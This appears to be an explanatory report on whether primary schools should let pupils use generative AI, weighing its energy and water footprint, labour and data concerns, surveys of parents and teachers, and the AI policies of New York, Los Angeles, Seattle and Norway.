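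A general statement of values is a weak answer to questions about a company's labelling suppliers. When Silva's organisation asked Amazon about its suppliers, the company pointed to its supply chain standards. Sama had a certificate for ethical business and still scored zero in Fairwork's first assessment. Fairwork now certifies AI companies' supply chains at two levels. "Onboard" means the company has begun by letting Fairwork look for risks, while "Endorsed" means later audits have confirmed lasting improvements.

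One primary school is unlikely to get Google to answer questions about labour. A national ministry, or a state that offers Gemini to all its schools, has a better chance, and could give suppliers credit for their answers when it compares bids. England's planned certification scheme for educational technology would be an obvious place to add such a question.

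## Working out the electricity, water and carbon

A school can estimate how much electricity its pupils' chatbot questions use, and for text it is very little. The industry's total electricity use is growing fast, though, and the effects are heaviest in the few places where companies build data centres.

### Where the footprint comes from

A model's footprint includes the electricity for training it and generating its answers, the water for cooling, and the electricity, water and metals that factories use to make its chips.

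Training a model uses a lot of electricity in one go. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* cites a reported 0.31 terawatt-hours (TWh) for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), the unit on a household bill. But a model is trained once and may then answer billions of requests. Answering took about three fifths of Google's machine-learning energy, according to 2022 research cited in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), and models have since begun to write much longer answers.

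One more question from a pupil adds only the electricity and water used to answer it, because the chips and the trained model already exist. But companies build more data centres when they expect more requests, so it is fair to count a share of the electricity and water used for construction, chip-making and training towards a class's total.

### One class, one year

Google has published the most detailed figures of any large AI company. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text request to the Gemini chatbot in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, enough to run a 100-watt television for just under nine seconds. It also used 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops, and caused greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide.

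Suppose that 30 pupils each send ten text requests a week for 38 weeks, which makes 11,400 requests.

| | Per request | Class of 30, one year | 600,000 pupils, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.24 Wh | 2.7 kWh | 55,000 kWh |
| Water | 0.26 ml | 3 litres | 59 cubic metres |
| Carbon dioxide equivalent | 0.03 g | 0.34 kg | 7 tonnes |

Ritchie estimates that 2.4 kWh is about one tumble dryer cycle or eight miles in an electric car. The class uses slightly more than that in a year. The 600,000 pupils, a school system about the size of New York's, use about as much electricity as five American homes. If the teacher typed ten requests a week on a shared screen instead, as in the dragon lesson, the class would use less than 0.1 kWh a year.

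### What Google left out

Elsworth and colleagues did not count training, data storage, networks outside Google's control or the devices people type on. If training took two fifths of the total, as in the 2022 research, adding a proportional share would bring the class's use to about 4.6 kWh a year. The pupils' laptops probably add more than training would. If each child spends 20 minutes a week on a 15-watt laptop to send those ten requests, the class's laptops use 5.7 kWh a year, about twice what Google's data centres use to answer them.

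The carbon figure is low partly because Google deducts the clean power it buys. With that deduction, its electricity caused 94 grams per kWh, compared with an average of 345 for the grids that supply its data centres. Without the deduction, the class's total would rise from 0.34 kg to about 1.1 kg. The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assumes 640 grams per kWh for a data centre running on its own gas generators, which would bring the total to about 1.9 kg.

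The water figure covers only the fresh water that Google's data centres consume, mostly by evaporation in cooling. It excludes the water used by power stations and chip factories.

Multiplying a median by 11,400 is also slightly wrong, because a total needs the average. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very demanding requests pull the average up, which is a good reason when describing a typical request. Most nine-year-olds' questions are probably short, so the error may be small for a primary class. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, adds that Elsworth and colleagues never define a "prompt" precisely.

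### How far other estimates differ

Other estimates of electricity use are close to Google's. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* put a typical request at 0.3 Wh, replacing an older estimate of 3 Wh that people still quote. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) estimated a median of 0.31 Wh, with half of their estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. They work for Microsoft, which sells AI like Google does, but Epoch AI is an independent research group.

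Estimates of water and carbon differ far more. Mistral, a French AI company, worked with France's environment agency and reported that an answer of about 300 words uses 45 millilitres of water and emits 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. At that rate the class would use 510 litres and emit 13 kg. The water would flush a six-litre toilet 85 times, about as many flushes as 30 children use in three school days.

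Newer figures are scarce. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported in September that no AI company had published a comparison of its models' energy use. A month later, Adolf's *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (2026) still had to rely on the 2025 numbers.

The most recent per-request figures from a provider are much higher. Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) estimates that a typical request to Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, emits 0.4 grams in Sweden and 3.2 grams in Texas on identical hardware. At those rates, the class would emit between 5 and 36 kg. Berget AI sells computing in Sweden, so it gains from the comparison, and its business customers may send far longer requests than children do. But Sweden's electricity is much cleaner than Texas's, so the location of a data centre clearly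 matters.

It isn't clear whether 0.24 Wh is now too high or too low. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, says in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. The Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, tested open models in 2026 to estimate the energy use of closed ones such as GPT and Claude, and found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. Both findings could be true if companies use the efficiency gains to run larger models.

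### Pictures, video and long reasoning

A request can use much more electricity when pupils do more than ask short questions, or when the model writes out long reasoning before it answers, as some models do. Oviedo and colleagues estimated 3.91 Wh for a request with an output 15 times the usual length.

Generating video takes far more electricity than generating text. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports 7 to 320 Wh per clip, depending on the model, resolution and number of frames. Images took a tenth to a hundredth as much as video, and consumption varied 20-fold between image models. A rough working figure for an image is 2.4 Wh, ten times the figure for a text answer.

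| What each pupil does | Class of 30, one year | 600,000 pupils, one year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten text requests a week | 2.7 kWh | 55 MWh |
| Ten long-reasoning requests a week | 45 kWh | 890 MWh |
| One image a week | 2.7 kWh | 55 MWh |
| One video a week | 8 to 370 kWh | 160 to 7,300 MWh |

(One megawatt-hour, or MWh, is 1,000 kWh.)

*Video Killed the Energy Budget* (2025) found an even wider spread among seven open video models, from 0.14 Wh to more than 415 Wh a clip. One clip at the top of that range uses as much electricity as the class's text questions over nearly six weeks.

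Primary pupils hardly ever need the most demanding text models. Among open models that scored above 80% on AIME, a hard maths contest for American high school students, the chips alone used between 1.5 and 50 Wh per correct answer. The Sustainable AI Group estimates that companies' most capable models use nearly four times as much energy on average as their lightweight ones. A lightweight model can explain fractions well, but a teacher who wants the product that uses less energy can rely only on outside estimates.

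### Testing the campaigners' claims

Haimson's petition to New York's mayor and schools chancellor, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, quotes a prediction that data centres' electricity use in 2026 would "rival that of whole countries like Japan or Russia". The letter that NYC-DSA Tech Action signed repeats it. Each of those countries uses very roughly 1,000 TWh a year. The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. If their use grows by 17% again, it will reach about 570 TWh in 2026, a little over half the predicted level.

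The prediction was reasonable when people first made it, because in early 2024 the IEA thought that data centres and cryptocurrency together could use more than 1,000 TWh in 2026. It now expects data centres alone to use about 950 TWh in 2030, so the campaigners' prediction may come true about four years late. Many data centres have nothing to do with AI. Those built mainly for AI used 155 TWh in 2025, according to Ritchie's figures, though their consumption rose by 50% that year.

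World electricity consumption was 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres of all kinds used about 1.7%. The IEA expects their emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the world's electricity sector emissions that year. That is a small share but a large quantity, and it will come while governments are trying to cut emissions.

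The IEA estimates that AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, equivalent to 3% of the world's final energy use, if companies overcome the barriers to wider use. Supporters sometimes argue that AI will save more energy than it uses, but these savings would come from things like better-run factories and power grids, so they don't justify using chatbots in classrooms.

### The towns next to the data centres

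According to Ritchie's figures, data centres use about 5% of electricity in the United States, over 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia. They could account for up to half of the growth in American demand over the next five years. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could together need 50 gigawatts, more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers will probably not build all of them, but grid operators still have to plan for the requests.

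The petition says that data centres are raising New Yorkers' electricity prices, but it gives no figures for New York. A large new customer can raise prices where supply is tight, because the grid has to build power stations and lines, and other customers may share the cost. It can also lower prices by spreading fixed costs if the grid has spare capacity. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA, compares American states and other places from 2019 to 2024 and concludes that growing demand doesn't necessarily go with rising prices. But that period ended before the 50% jump at AI-focused sites, so the comparison is weak evidence that growing demand isn't raising household prices in Virginia now.

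It is clearer how data centres could cause the air pollution that campaigners worry about. Many American developers can't get a grid connection quickly enough and plan to burn natural gas on site, which produces nitrogen oxides that irritate the lungs. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of this on-site gas capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States. Kauf notes that 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction there are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. People who live beside a site that burns gas have a real complaint, but not all of these sites will, and 65 km is too far to tell who would breathe the fumes.

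Water use also matters locally. Each request uses only five drops, but a data centre takes all of its cooling water from one place. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Google says that its new sites in places short of water will normally use air cooling. This saves water but usually uses more electricity.

A school rarely knows which town is affected by the electricity and water used to answer its pupils' questions. A New York pupil's request may go to a data centre several states away. A school can ask the supplier where its data centres are, and a small company may be able to answer. Amira Learning, for example, tells schools that it stores American pupils' recordings in Ohio.

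### Two arguments that miss each other

The Decoder criticised Google's television comparison, arguing that the real impact comes from billions of requests a day. This is a fair criticism of Google. If the world's roughly 750 million primary pupils each sent ten text requests a week, though, they would use about 0.07 TWh a year, or 0.04% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. If they each made one video a week with the most demanding model in the table, they would use about 9 TWh, or 6%. Scale is therefore a good argument against children making videos, but a poor one against them asking text questions.

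Chatbot questions are a small part of the industry's electricity use. Ritchie works through an IEA estimate that allows a generous 1 Wh for each of 10 billion text requests a day, and finds that they use only about 2% of the AI-focused total. Companies don't publish where the rest goes, but she thinks the most likely explanation is AI built into other services, such as search summaries, advertising and social media feeds. If she is right, this embedded AI may account for more of a school's footprint than a chatbot it chooses to use.

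These calculations don't address objections to the industry itself. A parent may object to companies building gas plants beside towns, or adding hundreds of terawatt-hours of demand during a climate crisis, rather than to the class's 2.7 kWh. She may not want the school to buy from those companies, whether or not its refusal would change anything. But she can't use the effects of data centres in Virginia as evidence that a class's questions do much damage. Google's comparison with a television doesn't show that its data centres are harmless, either.

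### Laptops, radiators and car journeys

A school that wants to cut its emissions has much larger sources to work on than generative AI. The figures here are rough, but the differences are so large that more precise figures probably wouldn't change that conclusion.

A typical petrol car emits about 170 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. At Google's rate, a year of the class's text questions emits about as much as one parent's two-kilometre drive to school. If a gas-heated school burns 5,000 kWh of gas a year per classroom, which is plausible for an older British building, heating each classroom emits about 900 kg. Cutting that by 1% would save 9 kg, which is more than 25 times the class's yearly total at Google's rate and about two thirds of the total at Mistral's.

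The comparison most likely to affect a decision about AI is with devices. Making a small laptop emits perhaps 100 kg, so 30 of them account for 3 tonnes. Spread over five years, that is 600 kg a year, against 0.34 kg for the text questions at Google's rate or 13 kg at Mistral's. If a school buys a class set so that pupils can use a chatbot, making the laptops therefore accounts for nearly all of the footprint. If the school already has the laptops, keeping them for a sixth year would cut emissions far more than rationing questions.

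Some schools might prefer to run a small model on their own computers, so that pupils' words never leave the building. Adolf calculates that this usually takes more electricity than a data centre would for the same amount of text. For a few hundred short questions a week, the extra electricity is too small to outweigh the gain in privacy, unless the school has to buy new computers.

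## Weighing the reasons for and against

Answering a class's chatbot questions uses very little electricity, yet environmental harm was among the biggest worries of a group of Scottish pupils aged 9 to 11. Parents and teachers worry more about how the software affects children. Part of the difference arises because researchers asked each group different questions.

### What parents, teachers and pupils worry about

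When Hashem and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, surveyed 780 British children, they also asked parents to rate five worries about generative AI. Most feared that their child would see inappropriate content (82%) or false information (77%), trust the software too much (76%) or share personal details with it (73%). Only 41% worried about cheating at school. The researchers didn't ask about artists, data labellers or the environment, so the survey doesn't measure how much parents care about them.

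Of the 185 parents who knew that their child used generative AI, 76% felt positive about it. The share was 84% among parents who used generative AI themselves and 21% among those who didn't but lived with someone who did. Using the software may reassure parents, or parents who like it may be quicker to let their children try it.

The Turing team also surveyed 1,001 teachers, recruited through an online panel that doesn't fully represent the profession. When asked to describe their biggest concern in their own words, about half mentioned over-reliance on AI and about half mentioned the loss of critical thinking. But 64% thought generative AI was a great tool for pupils with additional learning needs, a use that researchers have hardly tested.

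The Scottish pupils, 40 children from two state schools, spent three days in workshops with the Turing team and Children's Parliament, a Scottish charity. Some chose not to use generative AI after learning how much energy and water it takes, according to Hashem and colleagues. Children of colour were often frustrated or upset when the image tools didn't produce pictures that looked like them. Many pupils preferred paint and paper. A workshop can influence what children worry about, and these pupils might have put concerns about labour first if they had spent a morning learning about a data labeller's work.

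Three other surveys were wholly or partly about primary-age pupils. *Generative artificial intelligence in Aotearoa New Zealand primary schools* (Coblentz, Dong and Gibbs, 2025) covers teachers who were unusually interested in AI. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) covers American teachers of all grades, and the National Education Union's *State of education* covers its members in English state schools.

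| Who answered | Main worry about pupils | View of environmental harm |
|---|---|---|
| 780 British parents | Inappropriate content (82%) | No figure |
| 1,001 British teachers | Over-reliance on AI (about 55%) | No figure |
| 40 Scottish pupils aged 9–11 | Not being able to tell what is real | A major concern |
| 266 New Zealand teachers of ages 9–13 | Weaker critical thinking (68%) | 25% concerned, 35% not |
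| 545 American teachers | AI as a shortcut to avoid work (76%) | No figure |
| 9,408 teachers in England | Weaker critical thinking (28% in primary, 66% in secondary) | No figure |

Primary teachers are less worried about AI than secondary teachers. In the same American poll, 32% of elementary teachers thought AI's effect on education was negative, compared with 47% of high school teachers, according to Ipsos' *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students’ critical thinking* (2026). But younger pupils also use AI less. In the Turing survey, 21% of those teaching 7- to 11-year-olds knew of pupils using it for schoolwork, compared with 70% of those teaching 14- to 16-year-olds. Primary teachers may have seen less harm because their pupils use AI less, so their answers are weak evidence that giving younger children accounts would be safe.

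Few teachers accept one of the main arguments for AI, that it will help pupils who have fallen behind. Only 3% of the American teachers said this described their view very or extremely well, and another 16% chose "somewhat well". In England, 14% supported the government's plan to offer AI tutors to disadvantaged pupils and 49% opposed it. The keen New Zealand teachers were more hopeful, and 78% agreed that AI could help with pupils' differing needs and speeds. These opinions cannot replace a trial, but if a head teacher buys an AI tutor that staff distrust, it may go unused.

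Teachers' unions have moved towards keeping young children away from the software. *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026) reports that Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, which has nearly 1.9 million members, called in May 2026 for no pupil-facing AI in elementary schools. Delegates adopted her plan in July, according to *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (Sparks, 2026). The plan also serves members' interests, with job protections and a tax on AI developers. Unions have a reason to resist software that might replace their members, although 68% of the American teachers in the NPR poll didn't expect AI to reduce the need for teachers.

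*Trust cannot be automated* (2025), by Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, begins with the question of who controls education when algorithms come between teacher and pupil.

### The New York letter

In December 2025, campaigners asked New York mayor-elect Zohran Mamdani's transition team for a two-year moratorium on generative AI in the city's schools. NYC Public School Parents (2025) posted their letter, whose signatories included parents, teachers, a law professor and a climate group. Haimson ran a version of it as a petition, which had nearly 2,000 signatures when children and parents delivered it to City Hall in April, according to Class Size Matters (2026). The campaigners describe public support as "overwhelming". That is too few signatures to show overwhelming support in a system of about 900,000 pupils, though 29 of the city council's 51 members later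 called for a pause too.

The campaigners wanted the city to stop signing new contracts for products that use AI. They also wanted it to pause products that pupils use directly or that mine their data, including AI embedded in other software. Their claims fall into three groups.

| Claim | Whom it concerns | How well it holds for primary pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Research has found no gains in learning | The child | Largely right for generative tools, because researchers have run so few trials |
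| AI weakens thinking and creativity | The child | Plausible when AI does the work, but most evidence comes from older students |
| AI "rewires your brain" | The child | Weak: an MIT team measured adults' brain activity as they wrote essays, which can't show lasting change in children |
| Feedback is biased | The child | Supported by a test on essays by 13- and 14-year-olds |
| Chatbots harm mental health | The child | Grave cases, mostly of teenagers using chatbots outside school |
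| Companies misuse pupils' data | The child and the school | Serious, but the law on anonymised recordings is in dispute |
| AI undermines the bond between teacher and pupil | The school | Depends on whether the software replaces time with the teacher |
| Contracts use money that could shrink classes | The school | True of any purchase, so the price matters |
| Data centres use as much electricity as Japan | People elsewhere | Too high for 2026 |
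| Data centres take drinking water and raise bills | People elsewhere | Water is a real problem in some towns; the campaigners give no figures for New York's bills |

The campaigners can justify a pause in primary schools just by pointing out that nobody has shown the products help young children, that some might do harm, and that most pupils would lose little by waiting. Without the claims about rewired brains and Japan, their case would be about as strong and harder to attack.

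A ban on new contracts would also cover software that only teachers use, so the case for it has to rest largely on cost and on harm to people elsewhere. The campaigners left out two of the best-documented examples of such harm, the treatment of data labellers and the use of artists' work. However, in June nearly 500 New York artists, writers and actors backed a two-year pause, according to ArtDependence's *NYC Artists, Writers, and Creatives call for a Moratorium on AI* (2026).

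The campaigners also link environmental harm to New York's children, who already suffer from floods, heat and polluted air. The memo published by NYC-DSA Tech Action warns that if big customers like the city's schools drive data centre growth, children "will" face more disasters. In the petition this became "may", which is more accurate because the schools' share of that growth is very small.

The demand is weakest on what should happen after the pause. The campaigners want the city to use the pause to build a process for assessing AI, but they don't say what evidence would justify ending the pause. Fortune reports that a coalition led by Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, wants a five-year pause across the United States and Canada and a permanent ban on any product that fails safety tests in that time. That gives companies a test to pass, but passing it wouldn't show that a product helps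 children learn.

The city chose a one-year moratorium instead of a two-year one, and it covers nearly 600,000 pupils (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026).

### Four ways to weigh the same facts

Two governors can agree on every row of that table and still vote differently.

Weingarten argued from precaution when she called classroom technology "a huge experiment on kids". This argument is most persuasive when a harm would be hard to undo and waiting does little harm. A company can't reliably recall a leaked recording of a child's voice, but a six-year-old who doesn't use a chatbot can start at 11. The argument is less persuasive when waiting also does harm, for example when a child's dyslexia goes unnoticed for two years. A governor who demands evidence about the effects of the software should also ask for evidence about the effects of delay.

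Another governor may compare expected benefits with expected costs, weighting each possible result by its likelihood. Suppose she thinks a reading tool has a one in four chance of adding two months' progress in a year, and a three in four chance of setting pupils back half a month because it displaces other reading. The expected gain is 0.5 minus 0.375, or an eighth of a month, about four days. If the same money would buy enough of a teaching assistant's time to add half a month, she should hire the assistant.

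This method is hard to use when the harms have no common unit, because nobody can say how many days of reading progress are worth a labeller's lost sleep. Most people may not have tried such comparisons. When Coblentz and colleagues asked teachers whether the benefits of AI in education outweigh its environmental harm, 60% neither agreed nor disagreed.

A children's rights approach limits what a school may do to a child to gain a benefit. It is usually based on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified. Under the convention, adults must make children's best interests a primary consideration, protect their privacy, educate them and listen to their views. A school that takes this seriously won't give up one child's privacy to raise the class's average reading score slightly. But the right to education can also count against a ban,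 for example if the ban takes away software that describes diagrams to a blind pupil. The convention also protects the underage data labeller in Pakistan.

Schools often forget children's right to be heard. In a separate Scottish project, 100 children in four schools took part in workshops on AI and their rights. According to Children in Scotland, one child wanted pupils to learn "how it works before we grow up". A head teacher can ask pupils for their views before deciding, though she need not follow them.

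Someone may also refuse to use AI because she doesn't want the school to take part in wrongdoing, whatever the effect of refusing. She has to show that the practice she objects to is wrong and that the school supports it or profits from it, and her case is stronger if the school could easily do without the product. This argument applies well to the mistreatment of labellers but less well to carbon emissions, since a school also emits carbon when it heats its classrooms and few people call that wrongdoing. With carbon the amount matters, so it makes more sense to weigh the harm from emissions against the benefits of using AI. It is less clear whether the argument applies to copyright, because people disagree about whether training a model on artists' work without permission wrongs them.

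### Whether one school's refusal changes anything

Supporters of AI often reply that one school's refusal to use it won't close a data centre or raise a data labeller's pay. That may be true, but it doesn't address parents' worries about the school's own pupils, who won't use the software in class if the school refuses it.

Even for harms outside the school, it is too strong to say that one school's refusal to use generative AI changes nothing. If a company adds one server for every 1,000 schools that sign up, most refusals make no difference, but about one in 1,000 stops it from adding a server. On average, each refusal saves a thousandth of a server, which is that school's share.

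One school's share of the harm can be tiny, and other customers may use whatever computing capacity it leaves free. It is unclear whether refusing would help or hurt data labellers, since many of them fear losing their jobs. So if only expected effects count, harm elsewhere is a weak reason for one primary school to refuse text chatbots.

Large buyers have more influence, and the New York campaigners wanted the city to use its "purchasing power and moral authority". About two months after New York and Los Angeles restricted AI, Google announced that it would turn it off by default for school pupils. The timing suggests that big customers matter, though Google may have had other reasons. Even an organisation as large as the American Federation of Teachers, which runs its training academy with AI companies, has limited influence. Sparks reports that, according to Weingarten, the companies had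 been slow to sign up fully to the academy's safety and privacy standards because they would have to change their products.

The New York campaigners never mentioned labellers, so their success gives Google no particular reason to pay labellers more. A buyer that states its conditions and offers to return when the company meets them probably has more influence than one that leaves for good.

A small school can set as strong an example for its pupils as a large one. If a teacher explains that the school won't buy a product until its maker treats workers better, a class of ten-year-olds learns that adults sometimes give up something useful on principle. They learn little if the school blocks the website without explaining why, and they may become cynical if their teacher bans chatbots on environmental grounds and then uses one to plan the lesson. The explanation also has to be accurate, and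 it isn't true that asking a chatbot one question wrecks the planet.

An example may not change what pupils do, either. Sari Beth Rosenberg, who teaches history at a New York high school, told Sparks that many of her students worry about AI's effect on the environment, "but they still use it."

### Whether a ban leaves children to learn about AI at home

Many children use generative AI outside school. LSE (2026) reports that children in a survey of more than 25,000 9- to 16-year-olds in 17 European countries used it for homework, searches, social media and games. Any school that decides against it will still have pupils who are already familiar with it.

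In the Turing survey, only 37% of the children said an adult had ever talked to them about what AI is or how it works. The figure was 71% among the small group of private-school pupils and 33% among state-school pupils, and this gap matters more here than the gap in use. If schools do nothing, many children whose parents can't explain AI will go without an explanation.

A school can close that gap by teaching children about AI without giving anyone an account. In a letter published by Class Size Matters, the New York council members asked for a pause "except for education on the multiple risks" of AI. In the NPR poll, 78% of teachers wanted schools to teach responsible use. The argument about home use is therefore a good reason to reject a ban without lessons on AI, but not a ban that includes good ones.

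Lessons that cover only the risks would be a poor substitute, though. In the Turing survey, 43% of the children who used generative AI used it to make fun pictures, and they will find it hard to believe a teacher who mentions only dangers. Teachers also need to know enough to teach the subject. Fewer than half of the New Zealand teachers felt confident about teaching responsible use, even though most were keener on AI than their colleagues. Coblentz and colleagues also surveyed 147 pupils, most of whom weren't sure what their school's rules were.

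A class can find the mistakes in a printed chatbot answer, and a teacher can show on a shared screen how a different wording changes the reply. But children can't practise resisting the temptation to ask a chatbot if they don't have access to one. That practice matters much more at 11 than at 6, which is a reason for schools that don't let pupils use chatbots to revisit the decision for the oldest pupils first.

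### A reading tutor that records six-year-olds

A hypothetical primary school is considering an AI tutor that would listen to six-year-olds read for ten minutes, three times a week. The supplier would keep the recordings until the contract ends and train its software on anonymised copies. A teaching assistant now hears each child read once a week, and the head teacher plans to give the assistant other work.

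The recordings are the deciding factor, because the school can drop a disappointing tutor after a term but can't remove a child's voice from a model trained on it. The benefit is uncertain, since young children in the American reading trials used their platform for only a few minutes a week and their scores didn't improve. Precaution and children's rights both favour refusing the offer as it stands.

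Suppose the supplier then agrees to delete each recording within a day and not to train on any of them. The decision now depends on whether the AI tutor would replace the teaching assistant. If it does, children lose a person who can laugh at the story with them and notice when someone is holding the book too close. If she keeps reading with them, and the school checks that the software recognises the speech of children with different accents equally well, a one-term trial would be reasonable.

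Parents could still disagree about using children's recordings for training. A parent whose daughter has a strong accent may be glad to contribute her recordings, while another may refuse to let any company keep their child's voice for even a day. The school can respect both by asking each family and giving children who opt out the same amount of practice with an adult. Parents whose son might have dyslexia may care mostly about how soon somebody tests him, which is a reason to arrange a test now.

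### An image generator in front of nine-year-olds

A teacher wants to run the 20-picture check for bias with her class of nine-year-olds. No child would type anything or have an account.

Most of the usual objections hardly apply here. The children do the predicting and arguing themselves, and no personal data leaves the room. Generating the pictures uses roughly 48 Wh, about as much as a small laptop uses in three hours. The teacher should make the pictures beforehand, because simple requests in the Turing workshops occasionally produced inappropriate images, which the researchers kept from the children. She should also think about children who may notice that nobody in the pictures looks like them.

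The decision depends on whether the school is willing to use a product that its makers trained on artists' work without permission. The harm to the pupils is so small that the objection has to rest on principle. The lesson is probably justified for most schools, because it teaches children to question AI-generated pictures and doesn't replace an illustrator's work. Printing one of the pictures on the cover of the school magazine would be harder to defend.

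A parent who illustrates books may not accept that distinction, and could reasonably say that a school wouldn't show a pirated film to teach children about piracy. The teacher might reply that the law on training is unsettled, and that children can't judge what they have never seen. The teacher could partly meet the objection by using pictures that researchers have already published, which requires no new request to the company, though the illustrator might still see the lesson as an advertisement.

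### An open chatbot for ten-year-olds' homework

In the last case, a school wants to give ten-year-olds accounts with an open chatbot for homework help. The head teacher points out that some pupils have nobody at home who can explain long division.

The risk of offloading is the deciding reason to keep open chatbots out of homework for now. Homework is usually practice, and an open chatbot will do the practice for any child who asks, when no teacher is there to notice. Of the 397 teachers in the Turing team's survey who knew of pupils using generative AI for schoolwork, 57% said that pupils handed in its work as their own. Most of those teachers taught older pupils, but a ten-year-old can copy out an answer too. Pupils lose little by waiting if the school offers other help, such as a homework club or a practice program that gives hints.

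Concerns about data, bias and electricity use are relevant here, but the answer would be the same without them. A different task would change the answer. For example, pupils could take home a printed chatbot answer about a topic they have just studied and look for what is wrong with it. Children without an internet connection could do this too.

The strongest disagreement is over children who already use chatbots. In the Turing survey, 58% of these children used ChatGPT and 27% used My AI, Snapchat's chatbot. A parent might prefer a school account, which staff can check and switch off, to an app that nobody monitors. That is sensible, but children could still use the app, and the school would be telling classmates who don't use chatbots to start.

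## Setting the terms of use

After weighing the arguments, a school has to write down who may use which tools and how it will find out if someone breaks the rules. School systems published very different policies in 2025 and 2026. The American ones are easiest to compare because reporters and parents have closely followed what happened after the announcements.

### New York City

In 2026–27, New York City Public Schools forbids software with pupil-facing generative AI from 2-K, its classes for two-year-olds, up to grade 8 (about age 14). The official reason is that such software "can interfere with human interaction and hands-on learning". Mayor Zohran Mamdani also said he had yet to see a study without company sponsorship that showed benefits for elementary or middle school pupils (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor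 Samuels*, 2026). Almost no such studies exist for primary pupils.

Mamdani also compared AI to cooking, which a 16-year-old can learn but a 6-year-old can't do safely. The comparison supports a ban less than he suggested, since many 6-year-olds help cook while an adult watches the stove.

Disabled pupils can keep using any assistive technology listed in their legal support plans, and pupils learning English can keep using the tools they need. Ailish Brady, the mayor's education adviser, gave as examples eye-tracking software that lets a pupil with severe cerebral palsy type, and an app called "Hello!" that translates between teachers, pupils and parents. Eye-tracking isn't generative AI, so it illustrates the exception to the city's new screen-time limits better than the exception to the AI ban. A teacher who wants software to describe diagrams to a blind nine-year-old would be safest getting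 it listed in the child's support plan.

Teachers may still use approved AI products for planning, but not to grade, monitor behaviour, or decide on a pupil's placement or promotion. Companion chatbots, which act as a friend, are banned for pupils of every age, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Outside groups that teach during school hours must follow the same rules, but after-school providers will only get guidance.

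The city checks products more carefully than it checks what happens in classrooms. Every product must pass its privacy review, and the city says it will re-examine all classroom technology and bar anything that isn't "mission-critical to learning". When reporters asked about enforcement in class, Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to comply, and he named no penalty. The moratorium lasts one year, though the city may extend or change it. In April 2027, a coalition that includes pupils, parents, teachers and technology experts will recommend what to do next.

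### Los Angeles and Seattle

LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026) reports that Los Angeles uses a web filter called Lightspeed on district laptops to stop pupils from opening any site or app that it classes as an AI tool, and that tablets have a similar filter. The block covers an estimated 378,000 pupils of all ages. The district describes it as a pause while a committee reviews how pupils use AI and what safeguards they need. The committee is due to report by the end of the school year.

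The Los Angeles decision changed little in the formal rules for primary pupils. K-12 Dive reports that the district had previously allowed approved AI tools only for pupils aged 13 and over who had completed lessons on digital citizenship. Younger children were already barred from using AI, and a filter was added in September.

The filter reduces pupils' privacy. The district's interim technology chief said that Lightspeed can record pupils' app use "to the second", and that parents, teachers and the board will be able to see the records. A school that restricts AI partly to protect children's data should ask whether it needs such a detailed log to enforce the rule.

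Clarridge (2026), in *Seattle schools are pulling back on classroom tech*, reports that on 9 November the district blocked Gemini, Google's AI search summaries and other unapproved AI for pupils of all ages. Pupils and staff can still use MagicSchool, one of the products that wrote harsher behaviour plans for Black-sounding names in Common Sense Media's test. Seattle Public Schools' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* explains that the district earlier restricted several common tools up to grade 5 (about age 11) because some content filters "don't work well enough for our youngest learners". Better filters could resolve that problem, but they wouldn't address New York's concern about human contact.

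Seattle also cut screen time. Pupils up to about age 8 now get at most 30 minutes a day. From January, those aged about 8 to 11 lose their individual laptops and get at most 60 minutes. A time limit may reduce young children's use of AI more reliably than a list of blocked sites, because it still applies when companies add AI to their software.

### Norway, Denmark and China

Norway's 2026 restrictions come close to a ban for pupils aged 6 to 13, which is all of primary school. The government had already been moving schools away from screens. It paid for more printed books, and in 2024 its education directorate recommended keeping mobile phones out of lessons. The main concern therefore seems to be basic skills rather than data. Municipalities run the primary schools, so they have to turn the national policy into device settings and instructions for staff.

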